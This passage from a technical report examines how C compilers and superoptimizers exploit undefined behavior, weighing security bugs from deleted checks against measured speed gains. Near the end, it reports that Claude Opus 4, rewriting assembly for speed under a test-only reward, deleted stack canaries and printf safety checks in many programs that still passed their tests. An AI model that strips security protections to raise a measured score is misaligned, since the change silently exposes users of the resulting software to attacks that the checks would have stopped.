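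In 60 of the 122 bugs, the compiler had removed code that mattered for security, such as a null test or an overflow check. In another 21, it let sensitive data stay in memory too long or reach a place it shouldn't. For instance, the kernel's random number generator overwrote a secret value with zeros after using it. Nothing reads the zeros afterwards, so a compiler can remove the write, which leaves the secret in memory. This optimization is valid, involves no undefined behavior and saves time, but it harms confidentiality, which neither the C standard nor the compiler's target covers. The kernel's developers switched to an erasing function meant to resist this optimization, but later had to fix that function twice, once because of GCC and once because of Clang.

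Xu and colleagues also surveyed 62 people with an average of seven years' experience in C, including 27 from industry and 21 graduate students. About 90% knew what undefined behavior was, but only 48% knew that compilers assume it never happens, and 42% knew that this assumption can create security bugs. Of the 23 who had encountered such a bug, more than half had at least once spent over two hours solving one or had failed to solve it. The researchers recruited through advertisements at a few universities and companies and through personal recommendations, so the percentages may not hold for C programmers in general. But many participants had a background in security or programming languages, so they probably knew more about undefined behavior than most C programmers.

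Researchers have more recently tried to produce these bugs automatically and to settle which reports count as such bugs. In *Detecting Compiler-Introduced Security Bugs via IR Mutation and Coverage-Guided Fuzzing*, Oh and Kim (2026) started from 34 small programs with security-sensitive patterns and made ten random changes to each in LLVM's intermediate representation rather than in C. They then compared the optimized and unoptimized versions on many inputs. Of the 230 variants that passed an initial filter, 23 behaved differently when optimized, and four of these were found only after an automated search for inputs that exposed the difference.

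These 23 cases are poor evidence about real software. In the main example, the original program tests `a + 10 > a`, and the tool's random change replaces the first `a` with `undef`, LLVM's stand-in for an arbitrary value. LLVM then removes the test, which the change had already made meaningless. Oh and Kim acknowledge that compilers might never produce such code from a real C program. They reported all 23 cases to LLVM's maintainers, who closed the reports because the behavior was intended.

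*CISB-Bench* (Pradhan, Saini and colleagues, 2026) collects 429 small C programs from old GCC and LLVM bug reports for testing detection tools. Two reviewers independently judged whether each program showed a security bug that the compiler had introduced. They disagreed on 60 programs (14%), and a third person settled those cases. The final count was 280 security bugs and 149 other cases.

The 280 can't be compared directly with the 122 in the earlier study, because Pradhan and colleagues also include miscompilations, such as one where LLVM failed to insert a bounds check the user had requested. They put only 25 of the 280 in a separate class where the source code already had undefined behavior and compilation made the consequences worse. They write that whether the compiler is at fault for these depends on the policy a user adopts.

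### Contract and intent

Compiler writers regard the standard as a contract that the program has broken. In the 2007 thread, Pinski told the reporter that the deleted check was written in "C+signedintegeroverflowaswrapping", while GCC is a compiler for C. A correct check could have tested `a > INT_MAX - 100` before adding. Pinski also argued that turning the optimization off for everyone would penalize people who had written their checks properly.

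The reporter objected that `INT_MAX` was impractical for large programs, which define their own integer types. These types can change size with the build settings and may have no named maximum, whereas the check `a + 100 < a` was written the same way for every type. More fundamentally, the reporter thought GCC's developers had a duty not to break the software that depended on them, whatever the standard allowed. The reporter asked why this optimization wasn't optional when GCC's risky floating-point ones were. Pinski answered that the cases differed because the floating-point option itself violates the C standard, and that the overflow optimization dated back to 1994. Another participant asked who would go through the millions of lines of existing code.

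The survey results suggest that many experienced programmers don't know C's rules on undefined behavior, and the Postgres fix shows that people can break those rules again while repairing a known violation. Maydell complained of GCC's tendency to "adversarial optimisation", in which a working program silently breaks when compiled with a later version of the compiler.

In 2008, the US government's computer emergency team, US-CERT, published a warning after GCC removed a pointer overflow check from plan9port. US-CERT advised programmers to avoid newer versions of GCC. GCC's developers objected that many other compilers removed such checks too, and US-CERT changed "gcc" in the warning to "some C compilers". The comparison of 12 compilers later supported the developers' claim.

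Code that a compiler can harmlessly remove often has the same form as a safety check, which makes it hard for a compiler to recognize what a programmer evidently meant, as the critics assume it could. A person can learn what the check in `fallocate` is for by reading the comment, but compilers ignore comments. Wang and colleagues give the example of a function that reads through a pointer and then uses a macro, a reusable snippet of code, that begins with its own null test. The programmer never wrote a test at that spot and loses nothing if the compiler removes it, but to the compiler it looks the same as the check in the tun driver. STACK produced so many false warnings of this sort that its designers made it ignore code from macros and from functions that the compiler had copied into their callers.

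A warning would at least have told programmers that the compiler had removed a check. After the tun exploit, Sabin (2009), in *Linux 2.6.30+/SELinux/RHEL5 test kernel 0day, exploiting the unexploitable*, suggested that GCC was missing an option. When a reader of *It's Time to Get Serious About Exploiting Undefined Behavior* asked why compilers don't notify the programmer, the author replied that generating fast code and good diagnostics are almost entirely separate jobs. Xu and colleagues found that `-Wall`, which turns on a large set of common warnings, caught only 20% of the undefined-behavior cases they had reproduced for GCC and 27% for Clang. STACK shows that more precise warnings are possible, but analyzing Debian with it took about 150 days of processor time.

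### Options and friendlier dialects

Compiler writers offered a set of options as a compromise. With `-fwrapv`, signed integers wrap around on overflow, and with `-ftrapv`, the program is supposed to stop. There are similar options for null pointers and loops. A project can adopt one by changing a line in its build settings, without rewriting code or waiting for a standards committee, which is probably why the kernel could adopt the null-pointer option within days.

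But somebody has to know that the option exists and that the program needs it. The options have also had bugs. In the 2007 thread, Pinski suggested `-ftrapv`, and a user pointed to a report that it didn't work. The set of kernel patches that switched on the null-pointer option also dropped `-fwrapv` because of a bug in GCC 4.1. Xu and colleagues tested a combination of options chosen to block all the undefined-behavior bugs in their collection, but it blocked only 53% of them with GCC and 55% with Clang. Switching off optimization altogether blocked 79% and 93%, but made programs around three times slower.

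Others have proposed a "friendly" dialect of C that would replace much of the undefined behavior with predictable behavior, protecting programmers by default. Wang and colleagues cite two such proposals, from 2012 and 2014, but say it was unclear how to remove undefined behavior from the standard without slowing programs down considerably. A dialect also requires agreement on how to define many behaviors, whereas an option such as `-fwrapv` defines only one. C23 still leaves signed overflow undefined.

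The people in the 2007 thread didn't agree on how much speed C programs would lose if signed overflow were defined to wrap around, as it is under `-fwrapv`. The reporter found that adding two very large numbers took 84 processor cycles normally and 82 with `-fwrapv`, so the optimization had gained nothing in this test. Pinski replied that the benefit comes mostly in loops and in code that checks array bounds, which this program didn't have. One participant complained that GCC's maintainers had offered only made-up examples in place of benchmarks.

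Bug reports are a poor source for how much speed a compiler gains by removing safety checks, because people file them when something breaks, not when a program runs slightly faster. Surveys that collect these reports have the same bias. Xu and colleagues found that their combination of options slowed the SPEC benchmarks by 18% with GCC and 7% with Clang, but those figures cover many optimizations at once, most of them unrelated to deleted safety checks. In the driver that Teo compiled with and without the null-pointer option, the missing check was two machine instructions, a test and a jump, but Teo's patch includes no timings.

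## Controlled experiment: the speed compilers gain from undefined behavior

The 2007 dispute over GCC's deleted overflow check left open how much speed such optimizations add. Popescu and Lopes (2025) measured this in *Exploiting Undefined Behavior in C/C++ Programs for Optimization*. They modified LLVM so they could switch off its uses of undefined behavior one at a time, then timed 24 real programs. They concluded that the gains were minimal for the programs and the kinds of undefined behavior they tested.

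### Earlier estimates

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Undefined Behavior: What Happened to My Code?*, compiled the 12 integer programs of SPEC CPU 2006 with three options that restrict optimizations based on overflow, null pointers and pointer types. Ten programs ran as fast as they did without the options. The other two slowed by 7.2% and 6.3% with GCC, and by 9.0% and 11.8% with Clang. A small change to the source code of each removed the slowdown. The researchers also mentioned a 2006 report that floating-point programs built with IBM's compiler had slowed by nearly 50%.

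Ertl (2023), in *Re: Undefined Behavior Optimizations in C*, used the 2012 figures to put the overall gain for the 12 programs at 1.7% with Clang. Ertl had also tested eight versions of a small route-planning program with GCC. The optimizations made one version 4% faster, another 2% faster, and a third about 5% slower, and had no significant effect on the other five. Improving the program by hand made it 2.7 times as fast.

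Ertl was replying to Popescu, who had announced the project on a compiler newsgroup in January 2023 and expected to show that these optimizations bring more risk than speed. In another reply, *RE: Undefined Behavior Optimizations in C*, Lopes (2023) did not think the gains were negligible and pointed to a loop that ran 39% faster. Lopes advised measuring each kind of undefined behavior separately and warned that a fair study would take much more work than Popescu thought. One difficulty is that LLVM's optimizations add their own undefined cases to record facts they have already proved, and these look the same as those from the programmer's code. Lopes later co-supervised Popescu's master's thesis and wrote the 2025 paper with Popescu, so one of its two authors had expected larger gains.

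### Switching off 18 uses of undefined behavior

Popescu and Lopes found 18 ways LLVM 16 uses undefined behavior. Six already had options to control them, and the researchers wrote options for the other 12. The 18 uses involve arithmetic, the values a type can hold, promises about functions and loops, pointers and memory, and aliasing (whether two pointers can refer to the same memory).

Most of the options change the intermediate code that Clang passes to the optimizer. For instance, to make signed overflow wrap around, Clang leaves the "no signed wrap" flag off additions. The researchers wanted to stop the optimizer from exploiting undefined behavior without adding the overhead of detecting errors, though a few options do add instructions, such as a test before each division. They also extended Alive2, the refinement checker, to look for undefined behavior that Clang could have replaced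 with defined behavior. This turned up several uses of undefined behavior that they had missed when reading LLVM's manual and source code.

The 24 programs include OpenSSL, the SQLite database, a video encoder and LLVM itself. They total 7.3 million lines of code and have 129 performance tests, nearly all from a public collection called the Phoronix Test Suite. Ertl had objected to Popescu's early plan to choose benchmarks after seeing which code the optimizations changed, because it would look like cherry-picking. Popescu (2024) explains in *Performance Impact of Undefined Behavior Optimizations in C/C++* that the final choice depended on other criteria, such as whether a program ran only on the processor and compiled easily with Clang.

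The researchers used one Intel, one AMD and one ARM server, and built the programs two ways. In an ordinary build, the compiler optimizes each source file separately. With link-time optimization, it optimizes across files when it joins them into one program, so it can take into account how code in other files calls a function.

To reduce noise, the researchers ran each test on a single core at the highest priority. They fixed the clock speed at 80% of its maximum and turned off automatic speed boosts, the sharing of a core between threads, and the random placement of programs in memory. They kept the relative standard deviation between runs to at most 3% and ignored speed changes under 2%.

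These precautions do not remove every accidental effect. Adding a few bytes to one function can move a loop elsewhere in the program to an address where the processor runs it faster or slower, and the effect repeats on every run. Popescu cites an earlier study in which changing only the memory layout produced differences of 33%.

### Results by processor and type of build

The effects on Intel and AMD were much smaller than on ARM, both on average and at the extremes. Popescu and Lopes explain that these Intel and AMD processors can execute many instructions at once, so a few extra ones often take no extra time. On ARM, switching off uses of undefined behavior made programs slower on average in ordinary builds but faster on average with link-time optimization, in some cases by more than 10%.

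Link-time optimization also reduced the number of slowdowns and the number above 5%. Switching off all the uses of undefined behavior together gave the worst results on every processor, but the effects of the individual options were not additive. On AMD, each option alone slowed at least one test of simdjson, a fast JSON parser, but few of its tests slowed when all the options were on.

The thesis gives counts for an earlier version of the experiment, with 22 programs on Intel only. In ordinary builds, 125 of almost 2,500 combinations of a test and an option were slower by more than 2%, or only about one in twenty, and 42 were faster. With link-time optimization, 43 were slower and 115 faster. The counts are approximate, since a breakdown of the slowdowns elsewhere in the thesis adds up to 135. The two builds are not fully comparable, because three programs, including OpenSSL and LLVM, could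 not be built with link-time optimization.

A program can run faster when the compiler is allowed fewer assumptions, because one optimization can interfere with another. For fftw, a Fourier transform library, the researchers stopped LLVM from assuming that pointers of different types refer to different memory. One function then had 32 more arithmetic instructions but 283 fewer instructions for moving data, and the program ran 3% faster.

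### The 13% loss in simdjson

The largest loss that the researchers analyzed came from a loop in the simdjson benchmark that reads the same pointer from an object every time around. In simplified form:

```cpp
while (more_input) {
    p = this->impl;
    /* use p */
}
```

In C++, `this` points to the object a member function is called on. Since `this->impl` never changes, the compiler could read it once, before the loop. But the loop may run zero times, so the early read has to be safe even then. The compiler therefore needs a guarantee that `this` points to enough valid memory and that the address is suitably aligned, here a multiple of 8.

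Clang normally supplies both facts because calling such a function on anything but a proper object is undefined behavior. It marks 48 bytes as readable, although the read needs only 8. When an option removed either fact, LLVM left the read and two address calculations inside the loop. Each pass then executed three more instructions, and the benchmark ran 13% slower.

With link-time optimization, LLVM could recover both facts from the rest of the program. Popescu and Lopes write that this makes up for the loss, although the thesis describes the recovery as partial. The missing alignment shouldn't matter on Intel and AMD processors, because they can read from unaligned addresses. When Popescu reported this to LLVM's developers, they answered that pointers rarely have one fact without the other. In this case, the most valuable use of undefined behavior moved a read without deleting any safety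 check.

### Which losses a compiler could avoid

The researchers analyzed 12 large or revealing changes in speed:

| Program | Assumption switched off | Change in speed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| simdjson | objects are aligned | −13% | link-time optimization |
| simdjson | objects are fully readable | −13% | link-time optimization |
| espeak | pointers into different objects never meet | −4.2% | compiler work |
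| jpegxl | pointers stay within their objects | −4% | compiler work |
| pbzip2 | programs never use null pointers | −3.2% | compiler work |
| jpegxl | pointers marked `restrict` don't overlap | −2.2% | compiler work |
| zstd | shift distances are in range | −2.1% | compiler work |
| simdjson | the programmer's explicit promises hold | −4% | none |
| sqlite | data has its type's usual alignment | −3% | none |
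| john-the-ripper | programs don't rely on uninitialized data | −1% | fix a bug in the program |
| jpegxl | divisions are valid | +7% | not needed |
| fftw | pointers of different types don't overlap | +3% | not needed |

Five losses could be fixed with small or moderate changes to LLVM. In zstd, a compression program, the option added an instruction to keep each shift distance in range. Intel and AMD processors already do this as part of the shift, so the final code didn't need the instruction. But LLVM counted it when deciding whether to copy a function into its callers, which raised the function's score from 40 to 50, past the limit of 45. To fix this, LLVM only needs to stop counting the instruction.

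The loss in pbzip2, another compression program, came from `-fno-delete-null-pointer-checks`, the option that the Linux kernel adopted after the tun exploit. LLVM could no longer infer that it was safe to read a field early, even though the function had just read two other fields of the same object. Better pointer analysis would solve this.

The 4% loss in jpegxl, an image program, involved a loop that advances a pointer until it equals an end address. If the pointer could leave its object, it might skip the end address, wrap around memory and continue forever. The number of iterations was therefore unknown, so LLVM did not convert the loop to process several items at once. LLVM 19 can convert some similar loops by adding a run-time check.

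Two losses had no realistic remedy. The 4% loss in simdjson came from assumptions that its programmers had written into the code using a compiler extension. The parser first checks that its input is well formed, then reads it again on the assumption that no errors can occur. With the option on, the compiler turned these assumptions into run-time tests. It removed 13 of the 30 but had to keep the other 17, since proving them would mean showing that the first pass rejects every bad input. The loss in SQLite came from a frequent read of a shared variable. The read takes one instruction if the compiler can rely on the variable's alignment. Otherwise the program calls a library function that may have to wait for a lock.

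At least three of the 12 changes were accidental effects of code layout. The 2.2% loss in jpegxl happened because a function that the benchmark never calls grew by 16 bytes and shifted a loop in another function. The 7% gain also came from a shifted loop. According to the thesis, it appeared on a separate machine with a newer Intel processor, not on the main Intel server. The loss in john-the-ripper, a password cracker, is below the noise threshold, but it led the researchers to a bug, which they fixed.

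### How a loop can gain 40% and a program almost nothing

The best-known argument for leaving signed overflow undefined concerns loops like this one:

```c
for (int i = 0; i <= n; ++i)
    a[i] = 42;
```

On most current computers an `int` has 32 bits and an address has 64, so the program has to extend `i` to 64 bits on every pass before it can find `a[i]`. Using a 64-bit counter from the start is faster. The two versions differ only if `n` is 2,147,483,647, the largest `int`. If overflow wraps around, a 32-bit counter that passes this value jumps to −2,147,483,648, which is less than `n`, so the loop never ends. A 64-bit counter goes on to 2,147,483,648 and the loop stops. Because overflow is undefined, the compiler can ignore this case and use the wider counter, which Popescu and Lopes say makes the loop up to 40% faster on some processors.

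The effect on the whole program depends on how much time it spends in such loops. If a loop takes up a share p of the running time and becomes s times as fast, the new running time, as a fraction of the old, is

1 − p + p/s.

If a loop takes 5% of a program's running time and becomes 1.4 times as fast, the program's running time falls by 1.4%, which would count as noise in the study. If the loop takes half the running time, the saving is 14%. Lopes could therefore be right about individual loops even if most whole programs gained very little. Floating-point programs often spend much of their time in loops over arrays, which may help explain the drop of nearly 50% in the 2006 report.

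Programmers can often get the same gain by changing their code. One of the two programs that slowed down in the 2012 test had a loop with an `int` counter. Wang, Chen and colleagues recovered all the lost speed by declaring the counter as `size_t`, a type as wide as an address on their machine.

### Limits of the experiment

Popescu and Lopes caution that their benchmark programs don't represent every field, and that developers tune compilers for particular benchmarks. They probably missed some uses of undefined behavior, so the results for switching off all of them may be wrong. Their compiler options, LLVM, Alive2 and the benchmark programs could all contain bugs that affected the measurements. Alive2 also examines only one function at a time.

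The experiment also left some undefined behavior in place. A user called luu posted the paper on the forum Hacker News, where pcwalton, who works on the Rust compiler, gave this example:

```c
int g(int n) {
    int arr[3], i = 0;
    arr[n] = 5;
    return i;
}
```

A compiler will normally make this function return 0. But if `n` is 3 and `i` is stored just after the array, the write changes `i` to 5. The compiler ignores that possibility because writing outside an array is undefined, and the study's options don't change this. Another commenter denied that this counts as exploiting undefined behavior, but without the assumption a compiler could hardly keep any variable in a register while the program writes through pointers. Removing all undefined behavior would therefore probably slow programs far more than the study measured. Popescu and Lopes themselves cite tests of stricter protections,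 in which setting local variables to zero slowed the Linux kernel by 4% and a benchmark suite by 13%.

In the same discussion, LLVM developer Nikita Popov (nikic) pointed out that the paper doesn't explain why switching off single uses of undefined behavior tends to help programs built with link-time optimization, and that switching off all of them at once still made those programs significantly slower. Others disagreed about how many projects use link-time optimization, which can make builds much slower. Projects that don't use it can't recover lost speed this way.

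### Small gains and remaining risks

An optimizer may keep exploiting dangerous undefined behavior even when the measured benefit is small, because a compiler's estimate of whether an optimization is worthwhile doesn't include the value of a safety check that the optimization might remove. The experiment didn't measure that value either. Ertl had complained in 2023 that Popescu's plan had no way to quantify the risks, and Popescu and Lopes say they did not try to measure the benefits for security or programmers' productivity.

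Compiler developers sometimes stop using an assumption the language allows when it does obvious damage. C++ lets a compiler assume that a variable of an enumerated type, which has a fixed list of named values, stays within a certain range. Many programs combine these values bit by bit and get results outside that range, so they broke when Clang relied on the assumption. Clang now leaves it off by default, and Popescu and Lopes had to turn it on to measure its effect on speed.

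## Search experiments: superoptimizers checked by tests and by proof

Compiler developers write optimizations one at a time, so they can leave out an assumption that would break too many programs. A superoptimizer tries huge numbers of instruction sequences, nearly all of them wrong, with no one reviewing them. It keeps the fastest or shortest sequence that passes its acceptance check, so the result is only as reliable as that check.

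### Massalin's exhaustive search

*Superoptimizer* (Massalin, 1987) describes a program that takes a short piece of machine code for the Motorola 68020 processor and looks for the shortest sequence of instructions that computes the same function. The program uses a chosen subset of the processor's instructions and tries every sequence of one instruction, then every sequence of two, and so on until it finds a match.

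A superoptimizer's search is only practical if each check is very fast. Massalin's first version compared a logical formula for each candidate's output with the formula for the original. This amounts to a proof, but the program could check only about 40 candidates a second, enough to find programs of up to three instructions. Massalin then switched to running each candidate on a few inputs and comparing its results with the original's. The new version checked 50,000 candidates a second and could find programs 12 instructions long in several hours.

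The paper's main example is the sign function, which returns −1 for negative numbers, 0 for zero and 1 for positive numbers. A C compiler of the time used nine instructions, and Massalin thought a clever programmer could manage with six. The superoptimizer found four:

```
add.l  d0,d0    ; d0 = d0 + d0
subx.l d1,d1    ; d1 = d1 - d1 - carry
negx.l d0       ; d0 = 0 - d0 - carry
addx.l d1,d1    ; d1 = d1 + d1 + carry
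```

The input starts in register `d0`, and the answer ends up in `d1`. The carry is a one-bit flag. Additions set it when a 1 carries out of the register's top bit, and subtractions set it when they borrow.

| After | x = −5 | x = 0 | x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `add` | d0 = −10, carry = 1 | d0 = 0, carry = 0 | d0 = 10, carry = 0 |
| `subx` | d1 = −1, carry = 1 | d1 = 0, carry = 0 | d1 = 0, carry = 0 |
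| `negx` | d0 = 9, carry = 1 | d0 = 0, carry = 0 | d0 = −10, carry = 1 |
| `addx` | d1 = −1 | d1 = 0 | d1 = 1 |

Doubling the number moves its sign bit into the carry flag, and `subx` turns that bit into −1 or 0 regardless of what `d1` held before. The program has no conditional jumps, which are slow on many processors. It also relies on wraparound, which is safe here because the processor, unlike C, defines the result of signed overflow.

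Massalin chose the test inputs by hand. For the sign function, the first inputs were −1000, 0 and 456, which eliminate programs that always give the same answer or return their input. Every integer from −1024 to 1024 followed. In practice, a program that passed such tests was very unlikely to fail the logical check. Massalin therefore dropped that check, inspected the surviving programs by hand, and had "yet to find an incorrect program". Cox (2008) similarly writes in *Superoptimizer* that the sequences that pass aren't guaranteed to match the function, but they usually do, and a person can check them.

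This is encouraging but informal evidence, since Massalin doesn't say how many programs had passed the tests. A very short program has little room for special cases, so one that is right on 2,000 inputs is usually right on the rest. But exceptions are easy to construct. The 68020 also has 16-bit versions of `add` and `negx`, and a candidate that used them in the program above would compute the sign of only the lowest 16 bits of the input. That is correct for every number from −1024 to 1024, so the candidate would pass all of Massalin's tests. For 65,536, whose lowest 16 bits are all zero, it would return 0 instead of 1, though a person reading the four instructions would probably notice the error.

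Later tools kept a person in this role. In *A Synthesizing Superoptimizer*, Sasnauskas, Chen and colleagues (2017) mention one that Duncan Sands built for LLVM around 2010. It used tests to decide whether two pieces of code were equivalent. They call it unsound, meaning that it could accept a wrong replacement, but say this caused no miscompilations because the tool only suggested changes for developers to implement.

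### STOKE: errors as part of the cost

The number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length, so exhaustive search soon becomes hopeless. STOKE, a superoptimizer that Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken presented in 2013, searches at random instead. It repeatedly makes a small change to a program, such as replacing one instruction or swapping two, and scores the result:

cost = error on the test cases + estimated running time

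The error is mainly the number of bits in which the program's outputs differ from the correct ones. The time is an estimate based on how long each instruction usually takes. If a change lowers the cost, STOKE keeps it. If a change raises the cost by Δ, STOKE keeps it with probability

e^(−βΔ),

where β is a constant that sets how reluctant the search is to get worse. Accepting some bad changes allows STOKE to pass through wrong programs on the way to a fast correct one, which it might never reach by a series of correct steps.

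A small invented example shows how a wrong program can win. Suppose the original code averages two unsigned 32-bit numbers, rounding down, and avoids overflow by computing `(a & b) + ((a ^ b) >> 1)`. The test cases are the pairs (4, 10), (7, 7), (0, 255) and (1000, 2001), with the correct answers 7, 7, 127 and 1500. If every instruction takes one unit of time, three candidates score as follows:

| Program | Wrong bits | Time | Cost |
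|---|---|---|---|
| `(a & b) + ((a ^ b) >> 1)` | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| `b` | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| `(a + b) >> 1` | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The last program passes every test and takes half as long as the original. But its sum wraps around when it reaches 2^32. If `a` and `b` are both 2,147,483,648, their average is also 2,147,483,648, but the program returns 0.

For this reason STOKE has a separate validation step. When a candidate passes all the tests, STOKE uses a solver to look for an input that makes it differ from the original. If the solver finds one, STOKE rejects the candidate and can add the input to the tests. In the example, adding the input raises the wrong program's score only from 2 to 3, because 0 and 2,147,483,648 differ in a single bit. Lower scores are better and the correct program scores 4, so the search may keep returning to the wrong one unless the designer puts more weight on errors. STOKE can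 still avoid accepting it, because a candidate must pass every test and be proved equivalent to the original, however low its score.

A proof is only possible for code the solver can handle. Sasnauskas and colleagues report that STOKE could handle memory and floating-point instructions and, with another tool, loops. But most superoptimization research has used very short programs, and its usual datasets contain sequences of 2 to 15 instructions.

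### Souper: proof with facts about undefined behavior

Sasnauskas and colleagues built Souper, a superoptimizer for LLVM's intermediate representation. For each instruction that produces an integer, Souper collects the earlier instructions that contribute to the result and any facts implied by the branches the program has taken. It then looks for a more efficient way to compute the same value.

Souper uses the solver to find an arrangement of instructions that gives the right answer on particular inputs, then to check whether that arrangement is right on every input. If it isn't, Souper excludes it and searches again. It starts with replacements that need no new instructions, such as a constant, then tries those that need one, then two.

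In one example, a function switches on the remainder when an unsigned number `a` is divided by 4. The function adds 3 to `a` if the remainder is 0, 2 if it is 1, and 1 if it is 2, then returns `a & 3`, the remainder of the new value. Souper finds that the result is always 3, because the additions turn remainders of 0, 1 and 2 into 3, and a remainder of 3 is left unchanged. The proof depends on which remainder leads to each branch, so Souper passes those facts to the solver.

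Souper also gives the solver facts about undefined behavior. It assumes that the program never divides by zero and that additions LLVM has marked "no signed wrap" don't overflow. These assumptions follow LLVM's rules and let the solver prove more replacements correct. They also make Souper dangerous to programs that break the rules without visible harm. Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest that one might view it as "a hostile re-implementation of STACK", the tool that warns programmers about checks a compiler may delete. Several SPEC benchmarks misbehaved after Souper optimized them, unless the researchers turned off its use of undefined behavior.

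The researchers also used Souper to compile a much larger program, LLVM and Clang. When they ran the test suite on the result, 92 of about 17,000 tests failed. In every failure they inspected, LLVM or Clang had executed undefined behavior. They believed this was the cause, but acknowledged that they lacked strong evidence and that a defect in Souper could be responsible instead. All the optimizations behind the failures used facts from points where several branches come together, as in the `switch` example.

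The solver can also be wrong. Sasnauskas and colleagues once traced a misbehaving program to an incorrect answer from Z3, the solver they were using. Z3's developers quickly fixed the bug.

Even a correct proof covers only a program's meaning, not its speed. Souper compares versions of code by simple measures, such as the number of instructions. The Clang it optimized was 2.9 megabytes (4.4%) smaller than the ordinary version but took 2% longer to compile C++ code. Much of the reduction seems to have come from removing assertions that Souper had proved could never fail. Without assertions in the source code, the reduction was only about 0.6 megabytes.

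With its use of undefined behavior switched off, Souper made five of the SPEC integer benchmarks faster and seven slower, and the overall score fell from 36.3 to 36.0. This is surprising because the researchers had limited Souper to replacing values with constants, which should almost always help. They had not explained the slowdowns, but found that Souper's changes altered LLVM's later decisions about which functions to copy into their callers. With that copying switched off, all 12 programs became smaller.

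Souper was more clearly useful as a source of ideas. Microsoft's compiler developers chose 40 of its suggestions, generalized them by hand, checked them with Alive and added them to Visual C++. This made the Windows kernel about 0.1% smaller.

### Bug 20997: a correct proof about the wrong program

Souper's proofs start from the code that LLVM gives it. If an earlier optimization has added undefined behavior to a correct program, Souper can use it to prove a replacement that changes the program's output. Bug 20997 in LLVM's tracker is an example of such an optimization. The test program contains these lines:

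```c
int x0 = 4294967295, x1;
...
x1 = x0 > 0 && 1 > 2147483647 - x0 || 1 + x0;
if (x1) printf("x");
```

The number 4,294,967,295 is too large for an `int`, and Clang converts it to −1. The test `x0 > 0` is therefore false, so `&&` skips its second operand and the program never performs the subtraction. It then computes `1 + x0`, which is 0, sets `x1` to 0 and prints nothing, all without undefined behavior.

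Clang's optimized version did the subtraction first and combined the two tests without skipping either of them. In C-like form:

```c
t = 2147483647 - x0;           /* marked "no signed wrap" */
if ((x0 > 0) & (t < 1)) ...
```

When `x0` is −1, the subtraction gives 2,147,483,648, one more than an `int` can hold. Because of the mark, `t` becomes `poison`, LLVM's strongest kind of unreliable value. The combined condition is then `poison` too, and the program branches on it, which is undefined behavior under LLVM's current rules.

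An ordinary test would not reveal the mistake. On a real processor, `t` wraps around to −2,147,483,648, so `t < 1` is true. But `x0 > 0` is false, so the combined condition is false and the program correctly prints nothing.

A tool that relies on the mark can reach a wrong result in a few valid steps. The subtraction avoids overflow only if `x0` is at least 0, so the tool may assume that it is. Then `1 + x0` can't be 0, so `x1` must be 1, and the tool can replace the calculation with that constant. The program now prints "x". The solver's answer is correct because the replacement is a refinement of the code that LLVM produced, though not of the C program.

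The bug report mentions Souper only in the name of the directory where the reporter ran Clang, `souper-bug1`, which suggests that work on Souper led to the discovery. But Sasnauskas and colleagues do describe miscompilations with the same kind of cause. An incorrect LLVM optimization makes a defined program undefined, and Souper then exploits the undefined behavior, which nothing else in LLVM had done. They write that such bugs were hard to get fixed, partly because normal testing of LLVM seldom showed any effect.

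One developer traced the fault to SimplifyCFG, the part of LLVM that simplifies branches, which treated additions and subtractions as always safe to perform early. Another asked whether LLVM should remove the "no signed wrap" mark and keep the optimization, or keep the mark and leave the subtraction where it was, and soon concluded that eliminating a branch was likely to help more than keeping the mark. But removing the mark when moving an instruction wouldn't cover every case. In another example from the report, the marked subtraction was already in place, and LLVM only had to merge the branches after it.

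While these bugs remained, Souper's users could switch off the LLVM optimizations that caused them or tell Souper not to exploit undefined behavior, but either choice meant losing some optimizations.

LLVM's developers are still finding errors of this type. A recent patch, *Drop poison-generating flags when reassociating an icmp*, concerns comparisons with a flag indicating that both numbers have the same sign. One optimization could turn `i + 5 < 100` into `i < 95` and keep the flag. When `i` is −3, the original compares 2 with 100, which have the same sign. The new version compares −3 with 95, which have different signs, so the result is `poison`. The patch notes credit the discovery to a large run of Claude Opus 4.7 that was looking for bugs in LLVM.

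### SuperCoder: longer programs, checked only by tests

Language models can propose rewrites of programs far longer than earlier superoptimizers could handle. In *SuperCoder*, Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to improve assembly code that GCC had produced at its highest standard optimization level. They used 8,072 C programs submitted to programming competitions, averaging about 130 lines of assembly each, and kept 200 for evaluation.

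During training, the model earned nothing if its program failed to compile or gave a wrong answer on any test. Otherwise its reward was the speedup:

reward = old running time / new running time

Unlike STOKE's cost function, this rule never lets speed make up for an error. Wei and colleagues also tried a version that gave partial credit for passing some tests, but its average speedup was lower, at 1.38×.

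Before training, 61.4% of the model's programs passed all their tests, and the average speedup was 1.10×. After training, 95.0% passed and the average was 1.46×. If a program failed or was slower than GCC's, the researchers used GCC's version and counted the speedup as 1×. The model still depended heavily on having GCC's version to start from. When it had to write assembly directly from the C code, none of its programs compiled.

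The researchers didn't prove any of these programs correct. The fallback to GCC's version protects users from failures that the tests detect, so the remaining risk is in the 95.0% that passed. The programs had about nine tests each on average, compared with more than 2,000 for Massalin's four instructions. Wei and colleagues point out that the tests executed 96.2% of the lines and 87.3% of the branches. This coverage helps catch errors in rarely used parts of a program, but it can't rule out errors that depend on particular values. For example, a single test executes all of the faulty averaging program above, because it has no branches.

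The researchers looked more closely at the rewrites by Claude Opus 4, the best of the 23 existing models they tested. In a single attempt, it passed the tests on 51.5% of the programs, with an average speedup of 1.43×. For the analysis, they let it make eight attempts at each program and kept the best. In one case, it replaced a loop that counted the 1 bits in a number with `popcnt`, a single instruction that does the same job. GCC avoids this instruction by default because the earliest 64-bit Intel and AMD processors lack it, so the rewrite won't work on those processors.

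Some of the changes removed security checks. In roughly a quarter of the rewritten programs that passed their tests, Claude had deleted the stack canary, a value stored near a function's return address. The compiler adds code that checks this value before the function returns. If it has changed, the program has probably written past the end of an array, and it stops before an attacker can take control. One published example also replaces `__printf_chk`, a version of C's printing function with extra safety checks, with plain `printf`. Wei and colleagues list these changes as optimizations and don't separate their effect on speed from that of other changes.

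Deleting the canary does no harm if the program can never write outside its arrays. The C standard allows the deletion even if the program can, because such a write is undefined behavior, so this report counts it as permitted use. But the researchers' stated goal was to match the behavior of GCC's assembly on every input, and the canary has a well-defined effect in assembly, where an overflow that changes it stops the old program but not the new one. The deletion would therefore pass a proof based on the C source but fail one that compared the two assembly programs, if any input could overflow an array. It passes the tests in either case because they check only the output on ordinary inputs.

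### Language models that propose, solvers that verify

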